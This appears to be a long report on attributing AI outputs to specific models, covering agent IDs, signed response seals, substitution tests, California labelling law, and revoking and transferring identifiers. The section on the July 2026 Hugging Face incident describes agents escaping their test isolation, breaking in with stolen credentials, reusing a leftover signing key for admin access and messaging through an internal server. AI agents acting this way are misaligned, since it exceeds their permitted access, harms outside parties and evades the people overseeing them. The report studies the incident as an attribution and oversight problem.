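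Attributes also vary in how specific they are. A list of earlier incidents could cover only this session, all of the same user's sessions, all hospitals using this version of the system, all uses of this version, or all versions. A list for one session will usually be empty, because most sessions are short. A list for all versions could lead readers to blame the current one for faults that its developer has already fixed. The hospital would learn most from incidents in other hospitals with the same version, if the people who reported them recorded the version.

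Chan and colleagues also suggest when to issue a new ID:

- A saved session that a user reopens keeps its old ID, because its history may explain its behaviour.
- A regenerated answer starts a new branch, with its own ID and a link to the session it came from.
- A system built from several instances gets a new ID with links to its parts.
- A fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier with a link to the original.

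The company running the system can't always apply these rules. A user could paste an old conversation into a new session, and the two sessions would look unrelated to the company.

The links between IDs matter most when agents launch other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user sets up an agent that directs several others, possibly run by different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might reach the same person by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time. The scheme would fail if the scammer used companies that didn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect calls without one.

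### Why anyone would present an ID

Scammers have no reason to use an ID, and even honest users have little reason to. Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to come from the parties they deal with. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an AI system moves a large sum. Websites could limit how fast visitors without an ID can act, which would hardly affect a person but would slow down an automated system. Software could warn users about agents without IDs, as browsers warn them about websites without a valid security certificate.

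The proposal recommends limited trials for the activities in which AI systems can do the most damage, such as moving money or contacting people. It would still let systems without IDs use services. People who run models on their own computers have no company to issue IDs for them. If services began to demand IDs, these users would need a free, automatic issuer like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates.

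A recipient can rely on an ID only if nobody changed it on the way, the claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Encryption and signatures can deal with the first three. Chan and colleagues leave aside the fourth and the accuracy of the ID's attributes, which may be the harder problems. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's safety. An ID that linked to this document would have passed every technical check. Similarly, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one.

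IDs could also harm the people who use them. If a criminal attached someone else's ID to an agent that sent spam, the innocent user might lack the expertise to show that the ID system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. IDs could also work like tracking cookies. Even if an ID reveals nothing by itself, a pharmacy, a bank and a political website that receive the same ID from an assistant could combine their records. Companies or governments could then use this information to influence the assistant or its owner.

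A new identifier for every session would make this tracking much harder, but it would also hide a history of bad behaviour from the next service. Outsiders have no need to connect the hospital's sessions, so it could use a new number for each summary and keep a private table that links the numbers to patients.

### Signing each response

An ID describes the system behind an output, but an investigator also needs to connect it to the output itself. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a way to do this with signatures. The Internet-Draft, dated August 7, adapts the methods that email services use to detect forged senders. If the hospital and Quayside used it, a request for a discharge summary would go as follows:

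1. The hospital's software generates a random exchange number of at least 128 bits, remembers it, and sends it with the patient's notes.
2. Quayside hashes the request exactly as it arrived.
3. The model writes the summary. Quayside signs the full response together with the exchange number, the request hash, the time, its own name and the model's name. Flores calls the result a seal.
4. The hospital's software looks up a DNS record under Quayside's domain. The record gives the location of a register, the name of Quayside's entry in it, and a hash of Quayside's public keys.
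5. The software finds the entry, confirms that its keys match the hash, and uses them to check the signature. It also checks that the entry lists the model's name and the web address that answered.
6. The software hashes its own copy of the request and compares the result with the hash in the seal.

The exchange number stops anyone from passing off an old response as a new one, because the old response carries a different number. The hospital has to choose the number itself. If Quayside chose it, the hospital couldn't tell whether the number came from an earlier exchange.

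The request hash lets the hospital detect changes made to its request after it was sent. Suppose a company between the hospital and Quayside deleted the line about allergies from the patient's notes. Quayside would in good faith sign an accurate summary of the altered notes, and without the request hash every check would pass. With the hash, the hospital's software would report that the request had changed but not reject the summary, since intermediaries often add instructions for legitimate reasons. The hash can't detect a deletion the hospital's own software made before sending the request.

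The DNS record limits the power of whoever runs the register. Someone who stole the register's signing key could publish a false entry for Quayside containing their own keys, but those keys wouldn't match the hash in Quayside's DNS record. The thief would need to take over the domain as well.

A provider can also declare that it signs every response, so that a missing signature counts as a failure. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the signature and the response would look like one from a provider that never signs.

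These rules would help expose dishonest resellers. Suppose a reseller promises Alder 2 but sends requests to a cheaper model, and both models' providers sign every response. The reseller can remove the signature, but the customer's software will detect that. It can't forge one without a provider's private key. If it passes on the cheaper model's genuine signature, the customer will see the cheaper model's name. For this reason, Flores lets customers accept signed responses that arrive through a third party, as long as the software reports who that party was.

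### What the signature leaves out

A valid seal can carry a false model name. If Quayside answered the hospital with some other model and signed the response as `ai:51/r7d3wq8n`, all of the checks would still pass. Flores acknowledges this limit but argues that the signature still helps the customer, because a signed false claim is harder to deny later than an unsigned one. Quayside's main way to deny it would be to claim that somebody had stolen its key, which under the draft's rules invalidates every seal made with that key. Flores therefore advises customers who may need the evidence to save the result of the check and a copy of the register from that day.

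The draft also recommends giving each fixed set of weights its own name. An alias such as `alder-2` can refer to several versions, so a seal that used it would show only that one of them had answered.

The signature can also leave out an agent's actions. Many services send a response in pieces as the model writes it, so Flores has the provider sign the details at the start and the complete text at the end. The draft includes two formats for this text, and both omit the model's reasoning and its commands to other software. If an agent deleted a database through such a command, the final signature would cover only the accompanying message. Providers could define a broader format, and responses sent in one piece don't have this problem because the signature covers everything.

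The system is also far from use. Flores describes open-source software that checks seals and a mock provider for testing it, but reports no working public register and no real provider known to sign its responses.

### Testing whether the signed name is true

Customers can check for substitution with statistical tests like those Zhang and colleagues ran on shadow APIs. The tests don't need the provider's cooperation, but they only show how a service behaved during the test, so they can't establish which model wrote a summary last month. They can also miss occasional substitution. If a service used a cheaper model for 2% of its requests, 100 test questions would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of never reaching it, and one or two odd answers would be easy to overlook.

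An investigator with the weights of both candidates, the exact prompt and the sampling settings could in principle test the disputed summary itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the investigator could calculate how likely each candidate was to write that text. Suppose the 4-bit copy wrote it, and that the copy's own text is typically about 1% more probable per token under the copy than under the original. A 300-token summary would then typically be about 1.01^300, or 20, times as probable under the copy as under the original.

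That sounds convincing, but the ratio varies a lot from one text to another. For small differences, the chance that it points to the wrong model is roughly

Φ(−√(nk/2))

where n is the number of tokens, k is the average difference in log probability per token, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 300 and k = 0.01, the chance is about 11%. Ten summaries from the same model would reduce it to less than 1 in 10,000. The test works much better when the substitute is a completely different model, because k is then far larger.

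Hardware attestation, which the Messous draft uses for its `ai-model-id` claim, relies on a trusted chip to measure the model. Hashing a large model can take minutes, but the machine has to do this only when the model loads. The result shows what is on one machine. To connect that result to the summary, Quayside would also have to keep the key that signs responses inside the measured hardware, so that no other machine could use it. The hospital would then have to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody has broken the chip's security.

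A cryptographic proof avoids this reliance on hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, as Northfield could for its training data, and then proves that a result came from those weights without revealing them. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. They tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Creating a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking it took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds.

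Liao and colleagues also show why the proof must cover more than the calculation. They changed the details attached to an ordinary proof of a model's calculation, and the proof stayed valid after six kinds of substitution. Their system ties the score to the request, the weights and the numerical settings, and it rejected every substitution they tried.

A less obvious limit is that the proofs require whole-number arithmetic instead of the usual decimals, which slightly changes the model. When asked which of two answers was better, the provable version agreed with the ordinary one in 93.5% to 99% of cases. If Quayside had served the ordinary version, running the provable version after the complaint might produce a different summary from the one the hospital received. The proofs also don't cover the conversion of text into tokens.

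| Method | Needs the provider's help | Evidence about one past response | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRP seal | Yes | A signed claim, which may be false | One signature per response |
| Statistical test | No | Weak if the candidates are similar | A set of test questions |
| Hardware attestation | Yes | Strong if the signing key stays in the measured hardware | Minutes of hashing each time a large model loads |
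| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Strong, but only for the provable version | 50 to 206 seconds to create, 2 to 5 to check |

Even if proving a summary took no longer than proving a score, a hospital that produced 1,000 summaries a day could need up to 57 hours of computing per day to prove them all. Liao and colleagues recommend their system for delayed audits. Quayside could sign every response and create a proof only when somebody disputed one, though it would have to run the provable version from the start and keep each request. In the meantime, the hospital could use statistical tests to look for substitution without Quayside's help.

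### California's hidden labels

California's AI Transparency Act already requires images, video and audio from generative AI systems to carry a hidden label that software can read. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) lists the label's contents: the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The label can hold this information or link to a website that does. Providers must include it only as far as technically feasible.

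The Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a later law, AB 853, delayed it to August 2, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Another amendment, SB 1000, took effect when the governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and removed a threshold that had limited the Act to systems with more than a million monthly users. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

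The Act doesn't cover text, so it would not have required a label on the hospital's discharge summary. For an image, the label would identify the provider and product version, but a version such as "2.1" may cover several snapshots if the provider changes the model without changing the number. The unique identifier could solve this, but the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, which predates SB 1000, lists "a unique identifier" without specifying what it should identify. One company could number each image, and another could repeat the same product code in every file. A number for each image would be more useful, because the provider could match it to its logs and find the exact snapshot.

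Each provider must also offer a free tool that reads the labels. Before the amendment, the tool only had to recognise the provider's own content, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A journalist with a suspicious image might therefore have to try one company's tool after another. SB 1000 lets providers use a qualifying third party's tool, so one tool could read several companies' labels. Identifiers under delegated prefixes would be another solution, since the prefix would show which company to ask.

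The tool can't reveal personal data without the person's consent, so it can show the journalist which system made the image but not who asked for it. This is sensible because the public can learn about the technology, while the police would need to approach the provider about the user.

Labels are most likely to be missing when somebody wants to deceive, since people can strip out metadata and sometimes remove watermarks. The Act tries to prevent licensees of a system from disabling its labels. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (August 2026), a provider that discovers a licensee has done this must revoke the licence within 96 hours. That rule is much harder to enforce against someone who has downloaded the weights anonymously.

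### Nine days to recognise its own agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard attribution can be even for the company that runs the models. OpenAI's technical report gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a security test, break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
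| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity in one of its own tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. On July 17, OpenAI was still asking whether it might be a victim.

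The two companies found the link through stolen credentials. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while investigating the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Nobody had designed the credentials or the server name for attributing an attack, but they worked for that purpose because they appeared in both companies' records.

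IDs that agents present voluntarily would probably not have helped. The agents were using other people's credentials, so the accounts pointed to users whose only involvement was leaving those credentials exposed. OpenAI's network could instead have labeled all outgoing traffic, outside the agents' control. But the agents reached the internet by a route that was supposed to block them, so labels would have helped only if OpenAI had applied them there too.

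A public register of servers and security contacts might have saved more time, because Hugging Face could have looked up the server's name and called OpenAI directly. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the name, so the saving could have been several days or nothing.

It was also hard to tell which model had done what. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part and repeated some of the steps. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. An investigator who relied on the key alone would have blamed the wrong model, because use of the key shows only that someone had access to it. The investigator also needs a record of which instance was running at the time.

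Outside verification covered only part of these events. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI had not yet recognised the agents as its own. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's account for that week.

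### Warnings that OpenAI had already traced

Identifiers can't fix a developer's failure to act on warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. Around May 26, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On the same day, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

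On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a particular security test, so attribution worked this time, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an internal server to fail, and investigators found that somebody had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs, and resumed its security tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

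Better identifiers could have made the earlier investigation easier. Many research runs shared one credential for that server by design, so the credential couldn't distinguish one agent from another. A separate credential for each run would have acted as an instance identifier. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, but the agents found another way out.

A shared incident number might also have helped. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise in early July that agents had been exchanging messages through the server, although other staff had seen this in May and June. If each team had filed its findings under the same number, the leaders could have read them together, though somebody would still have had to decide to stop the tests.

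## Revoking identifiers and credentials

Once an investigator has traced an error to a model, somebody may want to revoke something. People use that word for at least five acts, which have different effects:

| Act | Example | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring a name | Northfield's API stops accepting `alder-2` | New requests under that name | The weights, and old reports that cite the name |
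| Cancelling a signing key | Quayside reports that somebody stole its key | Trust in signatures made with that key | The model, whose outputs Quayside can sign with a new key |
| Withdrawing an approval | A certifier cancels the hospital tool's certificate | The claim that the tool meets the standard | The tool, unless a law or contract requires the certificate |
| Correcting a false record | A registry changes "16-bit" to "4-bit" | Reliance on the old description | The identifier and the model |
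| Ordering a model out of service | A regulator tells Quayside to stop offering its copy | Quayside's service | Copies on other people's computers |

Confusing these acts can do harm. If a thief copied Quayside's signing key, Quayside should cancel the key and replace it. If a registry instead marked the 4-bit model as revoked, it would push hospitals to drop a model that might have nothing wrong with it. A new key also wouldn't fix a model that leaves out allergies.

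None of the five acts deletes copied weights. Northfield put Alder 2's files online in March, and anyone who downloaded them can run them on a computer that never contacts a registry. A registry can mark the files' hashes as withdrawn, and a hosting platform that checks hashes can refuse to offer those files, but a quantized copy would have a different hash and pass the check. Flores also warns that somebody could obtain weights elsewhere and serve them under a provider's name. If nobody has stolen the weights, a developer has more control over a closed model because it can switch off the service.

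### Why a withdrawn identifier should keep resolving

People often need a model's record most after something has gone wrong. If an investigator looks up `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` and gets no answer, the model might have been withdrawn, the log might contain a typing error, or Eastgate's server might be down.

The DOI system keeps a permanent record, called a tombstone, of an object that is no longer available. DataCite lets a repository change a DOI's state from "Findable" to "Registered", which removes it from DataCite's search results but still lets it resolve. The repository then points the DOI to a tombstone page. According to DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages*, this page should give the full citation, the DOI and a statement that the item is unavailable, preferably with the reason. DataCite's *What should I do if the resource that a DOI points to is retracted?* also recommends adding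 a "Withdrawn" date to the metadata.

Software needs the same information. SND's *tombstone pages*, guidance from a Swedish research-data service, recommends a machine-readable version of the tombstone and the web status code 410 ("Gone"). The more familiar 404 means only that the server found nothing. For retracted articles, Crossref suggests putting "RETRACTED" or "WITHDRAWN" at the start of the title, so the warning appears wherever software displays the title.

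A registry for AI models should copy most of this, but it should keep withdrawn models in its search results. A hospital that searches for "Alder 2" before buying a service needs to find the withdrawal, even if it doesn't know the identifier.

The registry should also host the tombstone pages itself, because a developer that has gone out of business can't maintain one and a developer with an embarrassing model might not want to. DataCite leaves tombstone pages to the repository, and its generic page for repositories that can't make their own contains no details about the missing item. Even in the DOI system, about 3% of links fail to resolve, according to Crossref research quoted by Digital Scholarship.

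### A minimum status record

A status record needs to state what somebody withdrew, who withdrew it, why, from when, and what replaces it. Suppose the auditor discovers in September that its scoring code checked only the first allergy in each patient file. It scores the April answers again, and the number of complete summaries falls from 490 to 465 out of 500. The record for the old score would be:

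| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Score `ai:51/s5m8e2ya` |
| By | The auditor, with its LEI |
| Reason | Scoring error: the code checked only the first allergy in each file |
| From | Announced September 14, 2026; unreliable since first publication in April |
| Replacement | Score `ai:51/c8t1w5zf`: 465 of 500 (93%) |

The registry has to check that the party named in the second field had the right to revoke the identifier or credential. Northfield should be able to retire its own model's name, but not withdraw an audit it dislikes.

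The "From" field needs two dates because a problem often begins before anyone announces it. A reader who saw only the September date might assume that decisions made in June rested on a sound result. But if Northfield were only retiring a name, both dates would normally be the same and earlier reports would remain valid.

Web certificates use numbered codes for the reason they were revoked, but some of the codes are too broad to copy. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the code for "privilege withdrawn" covers both misused certificates and ones with inaccurate information. A model registry could use codes for sorting, but it should also require a sentence explaining each revocation.

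### How browsers learn about revoked certificates

A web certificate links a domain name to a public key, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate, and the signature remains mathematically valid until the expiry date, even if someone steals the site's private key before then. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* gives two historical reasons for revocation: DigiNotar, a case of malicious certificates, and Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers steal private keys.

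The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of CAs and browser makers, sets the deadlines. In the version in force since June 2026, a CA must revoke an ordinary certificate within 24 hours if it has evidence that the private key was exposed or that the check on who controls the domain was unreliable. For misuse or inaccurate information, it should revoke the certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days. If the certificate belongs to a subordinate CA, which issues certificates under another CA's authority, the limit is seven days.

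Until 2018, the 24-hour deadline applied to every listed problem. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) introduced the five-day limit because a sudden revocation could harm site owners who had no time to get a replacement. A hospital would face the same difficulty if a registry withdrew the discharge tool's approval at midnight over a clerical error, because the night staff might have to write every summary by hand.

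CAs publish revocations in two ways. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed list of revoked certificates. The CA must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, and otherwise at least every four or seven days, depending on whether it also offers online checks. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check the status of a single certificate. Browsers can store OCSP answers, which are valid for between eight hours and ten days, so a browser that got a "good" answer just before a revocation could keep relying on it until it expires.

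An online check also lets the CA see which site somebody is visiting. Since March 2024, OCSP has been optional and CRLs compulsory.

The rules advise browsers to check for revocation but don't require it. Many browsers have accepted a certificate when the check couldn't be completed, because otherwise an outage at one CA could block access to thousands of sites. This weakens the protection, since an attacker who can intercept a connection can often block the check too.

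Partly for this reason, certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. The maximum for new certificates fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. CA/Browser Forum (2023) also revised the rules for optional "short-lived" certificates, which now last at most seven days and which CAs don't have to revoke. A thief who stole a site's key could use that certificate for at most a week, even if nobody noticed the theft. The site would need a new key when it renewed, because the thief could use the old key with any new certificate issued for it.

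A certifier could approve AI tools the same way, issuing the hospital tool's certificate for a week at a time and renewing it automatically while the tool still met the standard. A model's identifier should never expire, though, because people may need to look it up years later. The rules for certificates are a poor guide here because they let a CA remove an entry from its revocation list once the certificate has expired. That makes sense for a browser visiting a site today, but an investigator studying an old incident may still need the entry.

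### Freshness in the AIRP draft

The AIRP draft, in which providers sign each response and list their keys in a public register, is stricter. Each copy of the register states how long software may use it, and the recommended limit is one hour. If the hospital's software can't get a new copy after that, it must treat responses as unattributed, so an attacker couldn't keep a revoked provider looking valid by blocking the update.

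The disadvantage is that an outage of more than an hour would make every response unattributed, including genuine ones. The draft lets the hospital decide what to do then. The hospital could hold summaries back or show them to doctors with a warning. Showing them is probably safer for patients who need to go home with a list of their medicines, provided a doctor checks each summary.

Flores doesn't set a maximum for the time limit, so a register's operator could choose a week and still follow the draft. The draft also doesn't include a way to push urgent revocations to users, though a register may add one. It recommends downloading the whole register instead of single entries, so that the operator can't see which providers a customer uses.

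The draft handles old signatures well when only a key changes. When a provider routinely replaces a key, it marks the old one "retired", and signatures dated before the retirement remain valid. If the provider instead reports the key as "compromised", those earlier signatures become invalid too, because a thief could have backdated a forgery.

The status of a provider's whole entry has no such date. If the register revoked Quayside's entry in October, a response from March would fail a later check, even though Quayside was in good standing when it signed the response. A dated revocation would prevent this without customers having to rely on saved copies of the register. Flores suggests an append-only public log of past registers as future work. The log would also help expose a thief who stole the register operator's key and used it to mark an honest provider as revoked.

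### The exposure window

The time during which people may rely on something faulty has four parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + publication time + cache lifetime

Suppose somebody steals Quayside's signing key. Quayside takes 24 hours to notice, 6 hours to decide to cancel the key and 1 hour to publish the change. Customers' software can use a stored answer about the key's status for 24 hours. In the worst case, a customer could accept forged responses for 24 + 6 + 1 + 24 = 55 hours. If stored answers expired after one hour, this would fall to 32 hours. If they lasted ten days, which OCSP allows, it would rise to 271 hours.

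A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day would produce about 2,300 in 55 hours and about 1,300 in 32 hours. Most customers would learn sooner than the worst case. If their software refreshes at regular intervals that don't all coincide, the wait for a refresh averages half the cache lifetime, so the average total delay is 43 hours with the longer cache and 31.5 hours with the shorter one.

Shortening the cache below an hour gains little. A five-minute cache would save another 55 minutes, but detection would still take 24 hours. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, so faster publication would have made little difference.

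The formula also assumes that customers' software checks for revocation and stops when it can't get an answer. If the software continues without an answer, as many browsers do, the window can stay open indefinitely.

### When an issuer loses its authority

Revocation can spread down a hierarchy. If the root withdrew Eastgate's right to issue names under `50`, somebody would have to decide what to do with Alder 2's identifier and every other name Eastgate had issued.

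Browser makers face this decision when they stop trusting a certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, after six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome would block certificates issued after November 11, 2024, but accept older ones until they expired. Certificates could last up to 398 days at the time, so the last of the older ones would have expired by mid-December 2025.

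Chrome judged the date by timestamps from public certificate logs rather than by the date on the certificate, which a dishonest CA could backdate. The timestamps also allow a cutoff in the past. If somebody had broken into a CA on a known day, a browser could reject every certificate logged on or after that day and keep accepting earlier ones.

Browser makers can set different cutoff dates. According to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, Apple's was November 15 and Mozilla's was November 30. A certificate logged on November 20 would have worked in Mozilla's Firefox but not in Chrome or Apple's Safari. Companies could also set Chrome to keep trusting Entrust on their own computers. AI offices in different countries might likewise stop accepting Eastgate's names on different days, so the status record would need to show which office had acted.

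Date cutoffs have since become a regular method. Google set a cutoff of July 31, 2025 for the certificate authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. An incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker describes a cutoff of September 30, 2026 for Firmaprofesional, whose certificates broke a Chrome rule requiring a separate hierarchy for website certificates.

Revoking an issuer's own certificate has much more severe effects. When DigiCert planned to revoke some of its intermediate certificates in 2026, it warned customers that most certificates issued from them would appear invalid and that revocation lists and online status checks would become unavailable. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require a CA that loses its right to issue certificates to revoke its customers' certificates within five days, unless it has arranged for status information to remain available.

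For AI models, the root should keep every name Eastgate issued before the cutoff. Poor management at Eastgate doesn't make `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` refer to a different model, and cancelling the name would break the citation in every report that uses it. The root should reject any name Eastgate issues after the cutoff and find another organisation to run the lookups. Crossref has done something similar on a smaller scale by helping a member point its DOIs to archived copies of its pages.

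Whether people can still rely on what Eastgate confirmed depends on why it lost its authority:

- If Eastgate ran out of money, its earlier records can stand.
- If an intruder controlled its systems from a known date, another issuer should recheck every record added or changed since then.
- If Eastgate had accepted payments to skip its checks, the root should mark everything Eastgate claimed to have verified as unconfirmed. Anyone could still check the file hashes and Northfield's signature without Eastgate's help.

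This review can't be delayed until the old records expire, although browser makers can wait for old certificates to expire. It could involve thousands of models, so issuers should prepare for it. Since December 2025, CAs have had to state publicly that they have a plan for mass revocation. The plan must set out what triggers a mass revocation, the timetable, and how the CA will contact customers, and the CA must test the plan every year.

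### Tracing the withdrawn audit

The withdrawal of Alder 2's April score also affects other records, but the registry can't simply pass it on to every model descended from Alder 2. The right response depends on whether the fault lies in the audit or in the weights. The table compares the scoring error with a worse case, in which the auditor withdraws its findings because it has discovered a backdoor in the March snapshot:

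| Record | Scoring error | Backdoor in the March weights |
|---|---|---|
| March snapshot, `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` | Shows the old score as withdrawn, with the new one beside it | Carries a warning; hosts may stop offering the files |
| April test run | Remains valid; the auditor scores it again | Remains valid as a record of what happened |
| Auditor's opinion that Alder 2 is reliable | Withdrawn until the auditor reconsiders it | Withdrawn |
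| Quayside's 4-bit copy, `ai:51/r7d3wq8n` | Any comparison that used the same scoring code needs correcting | Carries a warning until somebody tests the copy |
| June snapshot | No change, because the audit never covered it | Carries a warning if Northfield trained it from the March weights |
| Possible relative, `ai:51/h2x6p9fc` | No change | The registry asks the holder for training records |

All of the models keep their identifiers, whether the problem is a scoring error or a backdoor. After a scoring error, the registry should follow links to the results that rely on the faulty score. After a backdoor is found, it should also follow links to the model's derivatives, which may have inherited the flaw. It should warn about these derivatives without declaring them faulty, because quantization or further training might have removed the backdoor.

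The table has no entry for the hospital's tool because the registry's operators may not know that the tool exists. The hospital chose Alder 2 partly because only 2% of the test summaries had reportedly left out an allergy. The corrected figure is 7%. If the hospital's patients resembled those in the test, about 70 summaries a day would leave out an allergy instead of 20, and doctors who expected few errors might not be checking carefully enough.

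If the hospital has only a saved PDF of the audit report, nothing will prompt it to look for a correction. The auditor should therefore print the score's identifier and a link to its current status on the first page. The registry should also let anyone who relies on a result sign up for notices about it, so the hospital would hear about the withdrawal without searching for it.

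## Transferring identifiers between holders and hosts

A developer can sell a model while hospitals still use it and auditors still cite its identifier. Suppose Northfield sells Alder 2 to another fictional company, Westmere, in January 2027. The sale involves four separate transfers, which can happen on different days:

| What moves | When | Where an outsider could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the model | January 15, when the sale takes effect | The contract, which is usually private |
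| Legal responsibility | Depends on the law, the contract and the date of the harm | Perhaps nowhere until a court or regulator decides |
| Control of the registry record | January 20, when Eastgate approves the change | The registry |
| The place that hosts the files | March 10, when Westmere puts them on its own site | The address in the record |

On January 17, Westmere owns Alder 2, but the registry still lists Northfield and the files are still on Northfield's download page. An investigator who looked up the model that day would call Northfield instead of Westmere.

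Of the four, legal responsibility is the hardest to assign a transfer date. Even if Westmere agreed to pay claims about old discharge summaries, a patient might still be able to sue Northfield. A registry entry naming a model's holder doesn't determine who must pay for an accident.

### How DOIs move between publishers

Journals often change publishers, and their articles keep the same DOIs. Crossref's *Transferring responsibility for titles and DOIs* sets out four steps:

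1. The two publishers confirm that every DOI the seller has displayed is actually registered, and agree who pays for the registrations.
2. One of them requests the transfer and shows that the seller agrees to it.
3. Crossref links the journal to the buyer's prefix and sends the buyer a list of the existing DOIs.
4. The buyer updates the old records, usually by pointing them to its own website.

For example, an article with the DOI `10.1234/abcd` keeps that DOI after a publisher with the prefix `10.5678` buys the journal. The buyer can edit the article's record but must not give the article a second DOI. It uses its own prefix for new articles. If one publisher buys all of another's titles, Crossref can move the whole prefix to the buyer instead.

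Crossref also allows one organization to own content while another hosts it. In one of its examples, a publisher owns a journal and publishes the current issues, while another member hosts the issues from before 2010 and keeps control of their DOIs.

A model registry should copy the first step, because a forgotten DOI is difficult to register under the seller's prefix once a sale is complete, even if people have already cited it. Before it hands over Alder 2, Northfield should likewise register every snapshot and training run it has mentioned in public.

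Two other parts of the procedure would work less well for models. Crossref accepts a forwarded email or an announcement on the seller's website as proof of the seller's consent. That is probably enough for a journal, but an impostor who gained control of Alder 2's record could send hospitals to a harmful download. A model registry should require signed requests from both companies. After a transfer, Crossref's records show the buyer as the publisher of articles that the seller registered. This helps a reader find an article, but an incident investigator needs to know who held the model at the time of the incident.

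### How LEIs move between issuers

An LEI always belongs to the same company, so a transfer changes only the issuer that maintains its record. According to LEI ROC's *How to obtain an LEI*, guidance from the regulators who oversee the LEI system, the company contacts the new issuer, which then contacts the old one. The old issuer should not charge for the transfer.

GLEIF's *Service Level Agreement* (2024) requires issuers to verify that the person requesting the transfer has authority to act for the company, and to check the company's data against an authoritative source. It gives the sending issuer four business days to do its part and the receiving issuer three. The sending issuer removes its copy only after GLEIF's search page shows the code as "issued" again, so the record shouldn't disappear during the transfer. While the request is open, the record has the status "pending transfer",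 according to LEIReg, an LEI issuer. A company can cancel the transfer by submitting a signed objection form, and GLEIF's *Registration Agents Governance Framework* (2025) requires agents to act on it promptly.

GLEIF's *Lifecycle of an LEI Issuer* describes how the foundation chooses one or more successors to an issuer that closes and moves all its codes to them in bulk. If an issuer suddenly can't operate, GLEIF takes over its records within 48 hours, counting only business days, but doesn't issue or renew codes itself. The organization loses its issuer status if it hasn't confirmed within three months that it is operating again.

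This procedure was used when an issuer called GMEI left the system on August 22, 2023. DTCC's *GMEI Shutdown FAQ* explains that GLEIF assesses possible successors by the regions and types of company they are accredited for, their past service and data quality, and their ability to handle the move. If Eastgate closed, the root could move Alder 2's record to Marram in the same way, and `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` would still work.

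### Domain names and old prefixes

Domain names protect old references much less. A holder can move a domain to another retailer and keep control of it, much as a company can move its LEI. But if the holder sells the domain, the buyer can point it and every name below it to different computers. An ordinary DNS lookup doesn't show that the holder has changed.

The danger is greater when other identifiers depend on the domain. If Northfield sold `northfield.com` with the model, Westmere would gain control of any `did:web` identifier based on that domain. Westmere could then replace the public keys and sign new statements as if it were Northfield. Northfield should keep the domain, or at least retire those identifiers before the sale.

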